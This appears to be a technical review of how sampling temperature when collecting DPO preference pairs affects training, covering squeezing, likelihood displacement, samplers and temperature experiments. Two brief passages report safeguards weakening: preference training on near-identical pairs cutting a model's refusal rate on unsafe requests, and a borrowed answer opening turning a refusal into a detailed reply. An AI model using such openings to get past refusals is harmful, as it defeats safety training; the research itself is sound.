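Ren and Sutherland (2024) named this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. For a simple classifier with a softmax output, they prove that pushing down one label always lowers its probability and always raises the probability of the most likely other label. The remaining labels tend to lose probability, especially when the distribution is already peaked and the lowered label was improbable to begin with.

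One illustration of this used a classifier that had 50 labels and put most of its probability on seven of them. Pushing down the likeliest label moved its probability to the other six and barely changed the rest. Pushing down a label with a probability of about 1 in 100,000 sharply raised the likeliest label and lowered all the others, including those that had been fairly likely.

They then trained small language models from the Pythia and Qwen1.5 families with DPO on 5,000 ready-made preference pairs. As training went on, the chosen answers became less probable, and so did the rejected answers, rephrasings of both and unrelated sentences. The lost probability went to the tokens the model ranked highest. At each position of the chosen answer, they recorded the log-probability of the top-ranked token, and the sum across positions rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes through the data.

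One experiment tested whether improbable rejected answers were responsible by changing the supervised fine-tuning stage before DPO. One model learned to imitate only the chosen answers, as usual. The other learned to imitate the rejected answers too, so that DPO would not start by pushing down answers that were already improbable. Before DPO, the second model was slightly worse, winning 47% of comparisons against the first. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% according to GPT-3.5 and 60% according to Claude 3 Haiku. This is good evidence that the starting probability of the rejected answers matters, although the extra training may have helped in other ways.

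Mouiche and Bahi (2026) later had less success with this remedy when they applied it to Pythia-410M in *Gradient-Gated DPO*. The log-probability of the chosen answers fell by 12.2, compared with 11.9 under ordinary DPO. A fall of 11.9 makes an answer about 150,000 times less likely. The log-probability of unrelated answers fell by 20.3, less than the 27.6 under ordinary DPO.

Their remedy weakens the downward push on a rejected answer once it becomes improbable. One version takes the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities and halves the push when this mean falls to 0.10. At 0.02, less than 2% of the push remains. With this change, the chosen answers gained 1.2 in log-probability, and unrelated answers lost only 1.4. The gap between chosen and rejected answers grew by 8.5, compared with 14.5 under ordinary DPO, yet judges consistently preferred the answers of models trained with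 the change. Much of the gap that DPO normally produces therefore seems to come from pushing down answers that were already improbable.

Other follow-ups find squeezing in related settings. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) studies models that process images as well as text, and traces the problem to rejected answers that the model already scores as bad. For such pairs the weight σ(−m) shrinks, but often not enough to remove the downward push on the rejected answer. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reproduces the effect by treating rejected answers as training examples with a negative learning rate. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) extends the analysis to GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares groups of sampled answers. *SPS* (2026) reports that penalizing tokens of negligible probability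 in reinforcement learning concentrates the distribution and reduces diversity.

None of these studies varied the collection temperature, and much of the DPO evidence comes from answers that the trained model did not write. Answers that a model samples from itself are usually more probable, even at a high temperature. In the three-token example, a 200-token answer has an average log-probability of −39 when sampled at T = 0.7, −72 at T = 1 and −110 at T = 1.3, all measured under the model's unscaled probabilities. Even at T = 1.3, the geometric mean probability is 0.58 per token, far above the level at which the gate begins to close. An answer sampled at a high temperature may still contain several very improbable tokens, and squeezing occurs token by token. The off-policy experiments therefore probably overstate the damage from collecting data at moderately high temperatures, but they show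 one way it could happen.

### When avoidance becomes general sharpening

Under the avoidance account, training on hot pairs could make C rarer while leaving the odds of A over B at 10 to 1, or it could sharpen the whole distribution. In the single step above that rejected C, the odds of A over B rose to 22 to 1, even though the training signal contained no preference between them.

In theory, DPO should end up avoiding tokens selectively. Pan and colleagues show that if the chosen and rejected answers come from independent distributions π_w and π_l, the DPO optimum is

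π_DPO(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · ( π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x) )^(1/β)

An answer gains probability if it is more common among the chosen answers than among the rejected ones. Suppose A and B are both neutral, with the same ratio of chosen to rejected appearances. Their odds against each other then stay the same, however rare C becomes. If C is half as common among chosen answers as among rejected ones, the exponent cuts its odds against A or B by about half at β = 1 and by a factor of about 1,000 at β = 0.1.

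The first training step shows what can go wrong on the way. Let q_w,i and q_l,i be the shares of chosen and rejected answers that have token i at some position. If the text before that position is the same in both, the average change in the token's logit is

η(q_w,i − p_i) − η(q_l,i − p_i) = η(q_w,i − q_l,i)

The model's own probabilities cancel, so even if a high sampling temperature fills the data with rare tokens, those tokens have no average effect at this point unless the judge rejects them more often than it accepts them.

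The pushes from the chosen and rejected answers cancel reliably only where the answers share the same preceding text, up to and including the first token on which they differ. After that token, the answers put the model in different contexts, and each push acts partly on its own. On the rejected side, token i's logit changes on average by −η(q_l,i − p_i). If the rejected tokens are a fair sample of the model's output at T = 1, this average is zero, because many weak pushes on common tokens offset a few strong pushes on rare ones. If they are typical of T = 1.3, the distribution sharpens: A's logit rises by 0.068η, while B's falls by 0.052η and C's by 0.016η. Rejected tokens typical of T = 0.7 flatten the distribution.

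Chosen answers sampled at the same high temperature tend to flatten the model's distribution instead. The net effect depends on how many more rare tokens the rejected answers contain, and on how far what the model learns in one context generalizes to others. The distribution is most likely to sharpen across contexts when only the rejected answers are sampled at high temperature, or when the judge consistently rejects the answer with more rare tokens.

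Developers should be able to tell the two outcomes apart by measuring token probabilities. Selective avoidance would leave the odds among acceptable tokens roughly unchanged, whereas sharpening would raise the probability of the most likely token everywhere, including on prompts unlike the training data. A model that has only sharpened would behave much like the original model sampled at a lower temperature, which requires no training.

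Making rejected answers less likely can also be useful. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates the part of the DPO update that raises the probability of chosen answers from the part that lowers the probability of rejected ones. The second part had no clear effect on final results on data like the training set, but it did affect results on unfamiliar data late in training. This may help explain why DPO generalizes better than supervised fine-tuning, so removing that part altogether could make generalization worse.

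### Pairs that are too similar

Chosen answers can also lose probability for reasons other than improbable rejected answers. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term likelihood displacement for any case in which the loss falls while the chosen answers become less probable on average. They call it benign if the probability goes to answers that are just as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

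They produced it with a single prompt and one-token answers, where squeezing should not arise because both answers have the same context. Each prompt asked the model to agree or disagree with a statement. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest point, but other spellings of "yes" replaced it. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and much of it went to "Yes".

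This happens because the logits of different tokens are linked. The model computes each logit by multiplying a hidden vector, which represents the text so far, by a fixed-length vector for that token. Training moves the hidden vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose the vectors have two dimensions, with "No" at (2, 1), "Never" at (2, 2) and "Yes" at (1, −2). If "No" is chosen and "Never" is rejected, the difference is (0, −1). Moving the hidden vector one unit in that direction lowers the logit of "No" by 1 and that of "Never" by 2, so the gap widens as DPO requires, but it also raises the logit of "Yes" by 2.

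The same problem can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used preference pairs to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate on unsafe test requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. They then scored each pair by how similar the model's hidden vectors were for the two answers. Removing the pairs with the most similar answers prevented the drop, and worked better than adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss.

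Very low collection temperatures are risky because they produce pairs of near-identical answers, and very high ones are risky because of squeezing. There may be a useful range in between, but the theory does not determine which temperature to use. Similarity of wording is also a poor guide, because simpler token-based measures did not identify the harmful pairs. To know whether raising the temperature helps, a developer would need to compute the hidden-vector score at each collection temperature.

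### The quality of the chosen answer

The chosen answer may matter more than the rejected one, which has received most of the attention so far. Pan and colleagues started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 model that had undergone only supervised fine-tuning. For each UltraFeedback prompt, they gathered five answers from various sources and ranked them with a reward model. They then trained the model with DPO on different combinations of chosen and rejected answers and measured its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which was 12.7% before DPO.

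| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Win rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% |
| Best | High | 33.6% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% |

Changing the chosen answer moved the win rate by almost 11 points, compared with 3 for changing the rejected answer. Rejecting the worst of five answers gave the best result here, whereas Xiao and colleagues found that rejecting the worst of 400 was harmful. The two results are compatible because the worst of five is much less extreme.

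Improving the chosen answer usually widens the reward margin as well, so Pan and colleagues built further datasets to separate the two effects. Raising the quality of the chosen answers at a nearly constant margin added 7.1 to 8.7 points, while widening the margin with identical chosen answers added 0.8 to 1.4. Taken at face value, these results suggest that one unit of reward in the chosen answer added about five to nine times as many points as one unit of margin.

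By that ratio, DPO would probably do worse with the higher temperature in the earlier example. The higher temperature lowered the average quality of the answers and increased the spread, so the best of five answers fell by 0.42 and the margin grew by 1.16, which is less than three times as much. The estimate is rough because it comes from one model and the differences in quality came from different sources of answers instead of different temperatures.

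Pan and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why the chosen answers matter most. Suppose the chosen answers are fixed and the current policy generates the rejected ones during training. For small β, the DPO gradient is then approximately that of supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers, plus a penalty for leaving the reference model. The push on the rejected answers averages out to zero, as it did for unfiltered samples at T = 1. In their test, this form of DPO reached 37.6%, and supervised fine-tuning on the same chosen answers reached 35.8%.

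The size of the rejected answers' contribution depends partly on the temperature at which they were sampled. If the sampler draws them at T = 1.3, their average push is no longer zero, and training somewhat sharpens the model's distribution as well as teaching it to imitate the chosen answers.

DPO beat fine-tuning on the chosen answers by much more in Rafailov and colleagues' Reddit experiment, where each chosen answer was only the better of two summaries. Imitation works well when the chosen answers are far better than the model's own output, and comparisons are more useful when they are not. When the preference data consists of the model's own answers, the chosen ones are usually not far better than its typical output, so Pan and colleagues' results may understate how much rejected answers matter in that case.

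One of their experiments supports this. When they replaced 10% of the data with pairs whose rejected answers came from the model itself, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4%, a larger gain than any they got by changing the quality of off-policy rejected answers. With poor chosen answers, the same change added only about two points. Quality may be the wrong measure of a rejected answer if the answer's value depends on whether the model would write it, as it does for hard negatives.

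### Samplers derived from the loss

Raising the temperature spreads out the samples regardless of which pairs are useful for DPO. Two papers instead derive which pairs to collect from the loss, and they arrive at nearly the same sampler. *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (Shi, Zhou and Du, 2024) studies how fast DPO converges, and *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) looks for pairs whose gradient points towards higher true reward.

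The problem they address is that judges reveal differences in reward only through σ. When one answer is far better than the other, σ is almost flat, so the policy can misjudge the size of the difference without paying much for it. For a difference Δ, the slope is

σ′(Δ) = 1 / (2 + e^Δ + e^(−Δ))

A sampler can compensate by drawing each pair more often in proportion to 2 + e^Δ + e^(−Δ). A pair with Δ = 3 would then appear about 5.5 times as often as a pair with Δ = 0 that is equally likely under ordinary sampling. The constant 2 corresponds to drawing both answers in the ordinary way, and the exponential terms correspond to drawing one answer from a distribution tilted towards high reward and the other from a distribution tilted towards low reward.

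The true rewards are unknown, so both methods can use the policy's own estimate, β log(π/π_ref). In the version of Feng and colleagues, the two tilted distributions are

π⁺ ∝ π · (π/π_ref)^β

π⁻ ∝ π · (π_ref/π)^β

The first exaggerates what training has changed so far, and the second partly reverses it.

Shi and colleagues prove that, for a simplified policy with a separate logit for every answer, uniform sampling reduces the error by a roughly constant factor at each step. Their mixed sampler reduces it faster, roughly squaring the error at each step. With noisy gradients, this advantage disappears once the error is about as large as the noise. In tests on language models, a practical version of the mixed sampler beat ordinary DPO by 7.4% on one dataset and 5.4% on another.

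Feng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, using a reward model in place of human judges. Their sampler reached higher reward than the alternatives while staying closer to the reference model. When they retrained the model in rounds on fresh answers, they needed over 40% less labelling and computation for comparable performance. The same reward model supplied the labels and measured the results, so human judges might see a smaller benefit. Both theories assume Bradley-Terry preferences. Under this assumption, the sampler affects how quickly DPO reaches its optimum but doesn't change the optimum.

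These samplers are closely related to temperature. If the reference model were uniform, π⁺ would be the policy's distribution over whole answers at T = 1/(1 + β), and π⁻ would be the same distribution at T = 1/(1 − β). With β = 0.1, the sampler would pair an answer drawn at T = 0.91 with one drawn at T = 1.11. Real reference models are far from uniform, so the tilted samplers mainly vary the answers on which the policy and the reference disagree, without adding the random errors that a higher temperature would. At the start of the first round, the policy and the reference are the same model, so both tilted distributions reduce to ordinary sampling at T = 1. The theory therefore gives no reason to collect the first set of pairs at a higher temperature.

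## Experiments that vary temperature when collecting DPO pairs

A direct test of collection temperature changes only the temperature at which the model writes its answers, keeps the prompts, judge, loss and number of answers fixed, and compares the trained models. Two studies come close to this design. Wang and colleagues compared four temperatures between 0.5 and 0.8, and *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) also tried temperatures above 1. In both, the best temperature was just high enough to make the answers usefully different, but neither design rules out other explanations.

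### Measuring how typical an answer is

Raising the temperature makes a model's answers less typical of the model itself. To measure this, Wang and colleagues use the consistency weight, which they took from WPO, a variant of DPO. For an answer y of n tokens to a prompt x, it is

w(x,y) = exp( (1/n) Σ_t log [ π(y_t) / Σ_v π(v)² ] )

where every probability depends on the prompt and on the text so far, and v runs over the whole vocabulary. The sum in the denominator is the average probability of a token drawn at T = 1, because token v turns up with probability π(v) and then contributes π(v). The fraction therefore compares the actual token with what the model would typically draw at that point. If 20 tokens are equally likely, each has a probability of only 5%, but each also gets a ratio of exactly 1.

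In the three-token example, where A has a probability of 90%, B 9% and C 1%, the denominator is 0.818. Token A gets a ratio of 1.10, B 0.11 and C 0.012. A long answer with these probabilities at every position has a weight of about 1.01 when sampled at T = 0.7, 0.85 at T = 1 and 0.71 at T = 1.3. At T = 1 the weight of a long answer cannot average more than 1, but cooler sampling can raise it above 1. This explains how Wang and colleagues could measure 1.01 for answers that Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote itself. They report that a model's own answers usually score above 0.9 and answers from other sources below 0.6.

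The weight averages over the whole answer, so a single odd token barely changes it. Swapping one A for a C in a 200-token answer lowers it by only about 2%. The squeezing effect acts token by token, so two sets of answers with nearly the same weight could cause different amounts of squeezing.

### A small peak between 0.5 and 0.8

Wang and colleagues tested temperature on Gemma-2-9B-it, Google's 9-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model. For each UltraFeedback prompt, the stronger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote the first few tokens (four by default), and Gemma wrote the rest. They trained Gemma with DPO on the best and worst of five answers per prompt. The last column gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

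| Collection temperature | Average reward | Reward margin | Consistency weight | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1498 | 0.0148 | 0.91 | 70.9% |
| 0.6 | 0.1498 | 0.0153 | 0.90 | 71.9% |
| 0.7 | 0.1498 | 0.0157 | 0.88 | 72.4% |
| 0.8 | 0.1497 | 0.0162 | 0.86 | 70.6% |

They explain the peak as a balance between two effects. At low temperatures the answers are too similar, so the margin is small and the model learns too little from each pair. At high temperatures the answers stray too far from the policy.

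Between T = 0.5 and T = 0.8, the reward margin grew by 9% while the average reward hardly moved. If the scores were spread evenly around their average, the chosen answers also improved slightly, from about 0.1572 to 0.1578. Both changes should help DPO, so something other than the rewards must explain the drop at 0.8.

The differences among the four results may be due to chance. The results span 1.8 percentage points, and a win rate near 71% on AlpacaEval 2's 805 questions has a standard error of about 1.6 points if each verdict counts as a plain win or loss. Comparing models on the same questions removes some of this error, but variation between training runs would add some back. Wang and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 for their main results, although 0.7 scored half a point higher.

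Their other experiments give a rough idea of how much the consistency weight should matter. The table below compares four ways of getting the answers used to train the same Gemma model with DPO.

| Answers | Consistency weight | Average reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by Gemma at T = 0.8 | 0.91 | 0.147 | 68.4% |
| Begun by Qwen, continued by Gemma at T = 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.150 | 71.9% |
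| Written by Qwen, rewritten by Gemma | 0.68 | 0.151 | 68.4% |
| Written by Qwen | 0.54 | 0.151 | 65.8% |

From the continued to the rewritten answers, the weight fell by 0.22 and the win rate by 3.5 points, even though the reward rose slightly. At that rate, the 0.02 fall in weight between T = 0.7 and T = 0.8 would lower the win rate by about 0.3 points, much less than the 1.8-point drop in the temperature test. Either consistency matters far more near the top of its range, or most of the drop at T = 0.8 is noise.

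Answer quality can also matter more than consistency. At T = 0.8, continuations had a lower weight than answers Gemma wrote entirely by itself (0.86 against 0.91), but training on them produced a better model (70.6% against 68.4%). Some of this advantage may come from tuning, because Wang and colleagues searched for the best learning rate and prefix length for their own method but used published settings for the plain one.

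The borrowed openings limit how well the test's results apply to ordinary collection. In one case, the model declined a request to describe a specific event when it answered unaided, but gave a detailed account when its answer began with "A few years ago". Because an opening can determine what kind of answer follows, temperature had less influence here than it would on answers the model wrote from the first token. The test also stops at 0.8, so it provides no evidence about the temperatures at which samples from the tail become common.

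### Wrong answers drawn at a lower temperature

Jin and colleagues approached temperature through hard negatives. Their method, LarPO, borrows from search engines, which learn to rank documents by comparing the right one with wrong ones, and learn most from wrong ones that look right. They sort rejected answers into four grades of difficulty:

1. Easiest: a random answer that has nothing to do with the prompt.
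2. Easy: an answer to a different but related prompt.
3. Hard: an incorrect answer to the right prompt, sampled at a high temperature.
4. Hardest: an incorrect answer to the right prompt, sampled at a low temperature.

They tested the grades with Mathstral-7B, a mathematics model, on GSM8K's school-level word problems. The chosen answer was always correct. The rejected answers were random ones from UltraFeedback, related ones from other GSM8K problems, or incorrect ones from the model itself at T = 1 or T = 0.7. After three rounds of DPO, each harder grade produced a better model, so wrong answers drawn at T = 0.7 were more useful than those drawn at T = 1.

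Suppose, in the three-token example, that A leads to the right answer and both B and C lead to wrong ones. C causes 4% of the mistakes at T = 0.7, 10% at T = 1 and 16% at T = 1.3. Cooler sampling therefore concentrates the rejected answers on B, the mistake the model is most likely to make in use. Because DPO initially pushes against every rejected answer equally, fewer of those pushes go to mistakes the model would rarely make. The result fits the mismatch account. It also fits the squeezing effect, since the easier grades contain answers that are less probable for the prompt.

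Differences in the training problems could also explain part of it. The model makes fewer mistakes at lower temperatures, so fewer problems yield a wrong answer to reject. If the model solves a problem 95% of the time at T = 0.7 and 85% at T = 1, four attempts would include at least one wrong answer 19% of the time at T = 0.7 and 48% at T = 1. Unless the researchers match the problems, the lower-temperature dataset contains a larger share of difficult ones, and the model may learn more from these at any temperature. A cleaner test would use only problems with wrong answers at both temperatures.

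GSM8K also makes labelling easy, because a program can check the final answer and mark a fluent wrong answer as wrong as reliably as a garbled one. In open-ended chat, lower temperatures produce pairs of more similar responses, which judges mislabel more often. Hard negatives may therefore help less in chat than on GSM8K.

### Where cooling stops helping

Jin and colleagues also tested the effect of temperature on open-ended prompts. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it for three rounds at several collection temperatures and evaluated them on AlpacaEval 2. Lowering the temperature improved the trained model down to about 1 for Mistral and about 0.9 for Gemma. Below these points performance fell, because the answers to a prompt became nearly identical and the reward model could no longer make useful pairs from them.

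These results are evidence against collecting preference data at temperatures above 1, at least for these two models. The study used Llama-3-70B as the judge instead of GPT-4, which affects the scores considerably. Before any preference training, the same Gemma model had a length-controlled win rate of 47% with Llama as the judge and 36% with GPT-4. The scores therefore cannot be compared with those of Wang and colleagues, although the ranking of the temperatures may still hold.

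The paper is inconsistent about which loss this experiment used. The main text gives LambdaRank, which sums DPO-style terms over many pairs from a ranked list. The chart's caption gives the pairwise loss, which is ordinary DPO, and the appendix also describes repeated DPO, so DPO seems more likely. The difference matters because LambdaRank can include pairs of answers ranked next to each other, which cooler sampling makes especially hard to tell apart.

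In the same paper, Jin and colleagues ran a separate temperature search for their main results and got a different answer for the same Mistral model. They tried 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and chose 0.8 for Mistral-7B-Instruct and 1.0 for a version of the base model that had undergone only supervised fine-tuning. They don't report scores for the other temperatures. Since 0.8 was the lowest temperature they tried, the best one for Mistral-7B-Instruct could be lower.

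The number of answers per prompt may explain why a temperature of 0.8 worked best in the search, while lowering the temperature below 1 hurt results in the other experiment. The search used ten answers per prompt, whereas the paper's other DPO chat runs used two. Drawing more answers makes it less likely that they are all alike.

| Collection temperature | Two answers identical | Five answers all identical |
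|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 37% |
| 0.7 | 22% | 2% |
| 1.0 | 2% | less than 0.1% |

In this example, a developer who draws five answers at T = 0.7 wastes about as many prompts as one who draws two at T = 1. The match is a coincidence because the numbers are invented, but a larger pool always makes cooler sampling more practical. It also widens the expected margin, which reaches 3.08σ with ten answers. The larger pool could be one reason Wang and colleagues, who drew five answers, found their best result at 0.7. A collection temperature from one project may therefore not suit another that draws a different number of answers.

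At high enough temperatures, the text becomes incoherent and the labels become unreliable. *Intent Factored Generation* (Ahmed, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) sampled comments on news articles at increasing temperatures, with a short plan before each comment. The comments made sense when the plan was sampled at T = 1.2 and the comment at 0.7, but they were strings of unrelated words when the plan was sampled at 1.5 and the comment at 1.3.

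In a separate test, Ahmed and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to pick the better of two chat answers. When one or both answers no longer resembled natural language, neither judge reliably chose the more relevant one, even after the researchers swapped the order. A wide gap in quality usually makes labels more accurate, but this may not hold when one answer is gibberish. A developer who collects answers at temperatures high enough to produce broken text needs to filter it out before judging.

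### Whether the best data depend on the stage of training

A weak model may need different preference data from a strong one. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the model's own answers with the ready-made answers in UltraFeedback, which came from several other models. They trained three models for two rounds with every combination of the two sources. PairRM, a small preference model, labelled all the pairs. The figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

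| Round 1 | Round 2 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24.59% | 8.12% | 5.81% |
| Ready-made | None | 27.73% | 20.77% | 5.97% |
| Own | None | 34.04% | 13.70% | 4.21% |
| Ready-made | Ready-made | 27.83% | 23.77% | 6.44% |
| Ready-made | Own | 40.57% | 33.28% | 4.92% |
| Own | Ready-made | 36.36% | 22.22% | 5.73% |
| Own | Own | 44.52% | 19.16% | 5.55% |

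Llama, which Meta had already aligned with human preferences, always gained more from its own answers than from ready-made ones. Phi-2, a small model with only supervised fine-tuning, always did better with ready-made answers, and its own made it worse in the first round. Zephyr, in a version also with only supervised fine-tuning, gained most from ready-made answers at first and from its own afterwards. Wang and colleagues saw a similar split. A lightly tuned Mistral model improved more when trained on Qwen's answers than on its own, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it improved more when trained on their own.

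Sun and colleagues conclude that a model first needs diverse data, to learn what judges prefer, and later needs high-quality data, to refine what it already does well. To separate the effects of diversity and quality from the effect of which model wrote the answers, they trained Zephyr on answers from Llama. Llama's answers were less diverse than the ready-made ones but better, winning about 59% of comparisons with the chosen answers in the ready-made data. In the first round, training on Llama's answers raised Zephyr's win rate by 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for the ready-made answers. After a round of ready-made data, Llama's answers raised it by 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for more ready-made data. Quality alone cannot explain the first-round result, because the better answers raised the win rate less.

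Sun and colleagues use "diverse" in a narrow sense, to describe a dataset in which the difference between the log-probabilities that the model gives to the chosen and rejected answers varies widely across pairs. Ready-made pairs also compare answers from different models, which probably differ more in quality than two samples from Llama. The early benefit might come from these larger quality differences and have little to do with diversity.

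Either reading suggests that a model early in its training might benefit from a higher collection temperature. In the three-token example, the difference in log-probability between two 200-token answers has a standard deviation of 9 at T = 0.7, 16 at T = 1 and 21 at T = 1.3, so hotter sampling would count as more diverse on this measure. The search by Jin and colleagues is consistent with this, with 1.0 for the model that had undergone only supervised fine-tuning and 0.8 for the instruction-tuned one. But Sun and colleagues did not test this, because they sampled every on-policy answer at T = 0.7, with top-p 0.9 and top-k 50. UltraFeedback also gave Zephyr good answers that it would hardly ever write itself, which hotter sampling from a weak model cannot do.

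The paper also proposes a check for choosing between the two sources. A preference model compares the model's own answers with the ready-made ones, and the developer trains on whichever wins more often. On 2,000 prompts, this takes about 3% of the computation of one pass of DPO training. Before training, Llama's own answers won 62% of these comparisons, Zephyr's 40% and Phi-2's 23%, which matches the results in the table. (The paper's formula gives the share won by the ready-made answers, but its conclusions only make sense if the score is the share won by the model's own.) The check failed once. After a round of training on its own answers, Zephyr won 58% of comparisons but still gained more from ready-made data. The check would also be a poor way to choose between collection temperatures, because it measures only the quality of the answers, while the possible benefit of a higher temperature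 is greater contrast between them.

### Pairs made from two temperatures

Some pipelines sample the two answers in a pair at different temperatures to make them more distinct. In the recipe in NVIDIA's *Generate Preference Data for DPO*, Nemotron 3 Nano answers each prompt once at T = 0.9 and once at T = 0.3, without truncation. The same model then judges which answer is more helpful and correct, and that answer becomes the chosen one. NVIDIA advises widening the temperature gap if the judge returns many ties or unexpected results.

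When the two answers in a pair are sampled at different temperatures, the preference label may track temperature. If the judge usually prefers the lower-temperature answer, the most consistent difference between chosen and rejected answers is that the chosen ones contain fewer improbable tokens. DPO can then reduce its loss by sharpening the model's distribution, even if the answers don't improve.

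In the three-token example, suppose that A and B are equally good and that hot answers lose more often because of mistakes elsewhere in the text. The model picks B once in about 2,000 draws at T = 0.3 and once in 14 at T = 0.9, so when one answer has A at some position and the other has B, the B almost always comes from the hot answer. If the judge prefers the cool answer 70% of the time, A wins about 70% of these comparisons. For pairs that differ only at this token, the DPO optimum at β = 1 then multiplies the odds of A over B by 2.3, from 10:1 to 23:1. Sampling the original model at T = 0.73 would give the same odds. At β = 0.1 the factor is over 4,000, although training would normally stop long before reaching it.

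If the judge preferred the higher-temperature answer 70% of the time, the same process would flatten the distribution. If each temperature won half the time, the two effects would cancel and the labels would reflect only the content. Developers can check for an imbalance by recording how often each temperature wins. If it is strong, they could discard pairs until the two temperatures win equally often, or draw two answers at each temperature and compare only answers drawn at the same temperature.

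The judging setup in NVIDIA's recipe could add to the problem. The recipe always labels the higher-temperature answer A and the lower-temperature one B, so a judge biased towards the first answer would favour higher-temperature text. That bias could decide the verdict when the judge finds no difference between the answers, because the recipe allows only "A" or "B". Putting the answers in random order would stop the bias from systematically favouring one temperature. The judge also runs at T = 0.9, close to the setting that made judges less consistent in Yagubyan's test.

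*CantoneseLLM v2* offers evidence on both parts of this risk, although its developers varied the instructions and kept the temperature fixed. They drew two of their four candidates with an extra instruction to be extremely detailed, expecting those answers to be better, but the judge's scores contradicted this. For the smaller model, the plain answer won on 54% of prompts and the detailed one on 20%, with the rest tied. The developers labeled the pairs using the judge's scores. If they had used the instruction as the label, most of the untied pairs would have been labeled the wrong way round. Similarly, a developer cannot assume that the answer sampled at a lower temperature is better.

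The developers also required every chosen answer to be longer than the rejected one, and the models learned this preference too well. On multiple-choice tests that asked for a single letter, the share of replies that were just a letter fell from 70% before DPO to 10% after. In one test on Hong Kong law, the larger model's score fell from 89 before supervised fine-tuning to 77 after DPO, because 29 of its 84 replies did not begin with an option letter. DPO had taught the models to favor longer answers even when this meant not following instructions, and a difference in sampling temperature could separate chosen from rejected answers as consistently as length did.

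Jin and colleagues describe an experiment that could have measured the benefit of mixing temperatures, but their results table omits it. The experiment compares two answers sampled at T = 1 with a pool of four, two sampled at T = 1 and two at T = 0.5. Even with scores, the comparison would not have separated the effect of the second temperature from the effect of a larger pool.

Ahmed and colleagues use two temperatures within each answer. The model first writes a short plan, such as a few keywords, at a high temperature and then writes the answer at a lower one. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B with DPO on existing preference pairs, to which another model had added plans, and then varied the two temperatures when sampling from the trained model. For a given level of word variety, reward was higher when the plan's temperature was above the answer's than when the two were equal or the answer's was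 higher. At some high levels of variety, the advantage was over 25%.

This ablation varies temperature when using a trained model, not when collecting preference data. The method might still suit collection, because both answers in a pair would have plans sampled at high temperature and text sampled at low temperature. The plans would make the answers differ in approach, and if training used only the text, the preference label would be unlikely to track temperature. With ten attempts per programming problem, separate temperatures solved 55 of 182 problems at least once, compared with 52 for equal temperatures and 48 for ordinary sampling. A difference of three problems is too small to show that separate temperatures matter, so most of the gain may come from writing a plan at all.

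### Published collection settings

The table lists collection settings from the studies and projects covered so far. "Tested" means the developers compared several temperatures, and "adopted" means they used one setting throughout.

| Source | Year | Answers per prompt | Sampling | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* | 2026 | From different models | T = 0.2, top-p 0.9 | Adopted |
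| Wang and colleagues | 2025 | 5, with a borrowed opening | T = 0.6 | Tested, 0.5 to 0.8 |
| Sun and colleagues | 2025 | 2 | T = 0.7, top-p 0.9, top-k 50 | Adopted |
| *CantoneseLLM v2* | 2026 | 4, under two instructions | T = 0.7, top-p 0.8 | Adopted |
| Xiao and colleagues | 2025 | 5 to 400 | T = 0.8 | Adopted |
| Jin and colleagues | 2025 | 10 | T = 0.8 or 1.0, by model | Tested, 0.8 to 1.2 |
| NVIDIA | Undated | 2 | T = 0.9 and T = 0.3 | Adopted |
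| *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* | 2026 | 4 | T = 1.0, top-p 0.95 | Adopted |

All of these settings are at or below T = 1, but truncation makes them differ more than their temperatures suggest. At a position with the odds of the three-token example, the LLM-jp-4 settings exclude C but still allow B 9% of the time. At T = 0.7, A's probability rises to 96%, so a top-p of 0.8 or 0.9 excludes both B and C. The sampler therefore always picks A at such positions under the CantoneseLLM settings, and differences between those answers have to come from positions where the model is less certain or from the two instructions. Raising T from 0.7 to 1 would still leave A as the only option under top-p 0.8, so a test using that top-p could not detect an effect of temperature at these positions.

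## Temperature in rejection sampling

Wang and colleagues and Jin and colleagues found that the best collection temperatures for DPO were about 1 or lower. Rejection sampling can use higher temperatures because it discards the losing answers instead of training on them, so a bad sample wastes only the computation used to produce it.

### The best answer matters, not the average

When a reward model selects the answer to train on, the training data depend on the highest-scoring answers in the pool. In the earlier example, raising the temperature lowered the mean score from 0 to −1 and raised the standard deviation from 1 to 1.5, which made the best of five answers worse. With a large enough pool, the best answer is better at the higher temperature.

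| Answers per prompt | Best score, lower temperature | Best score, higher temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.31 |
| 28 | 2.01 | 2.02 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.76 |

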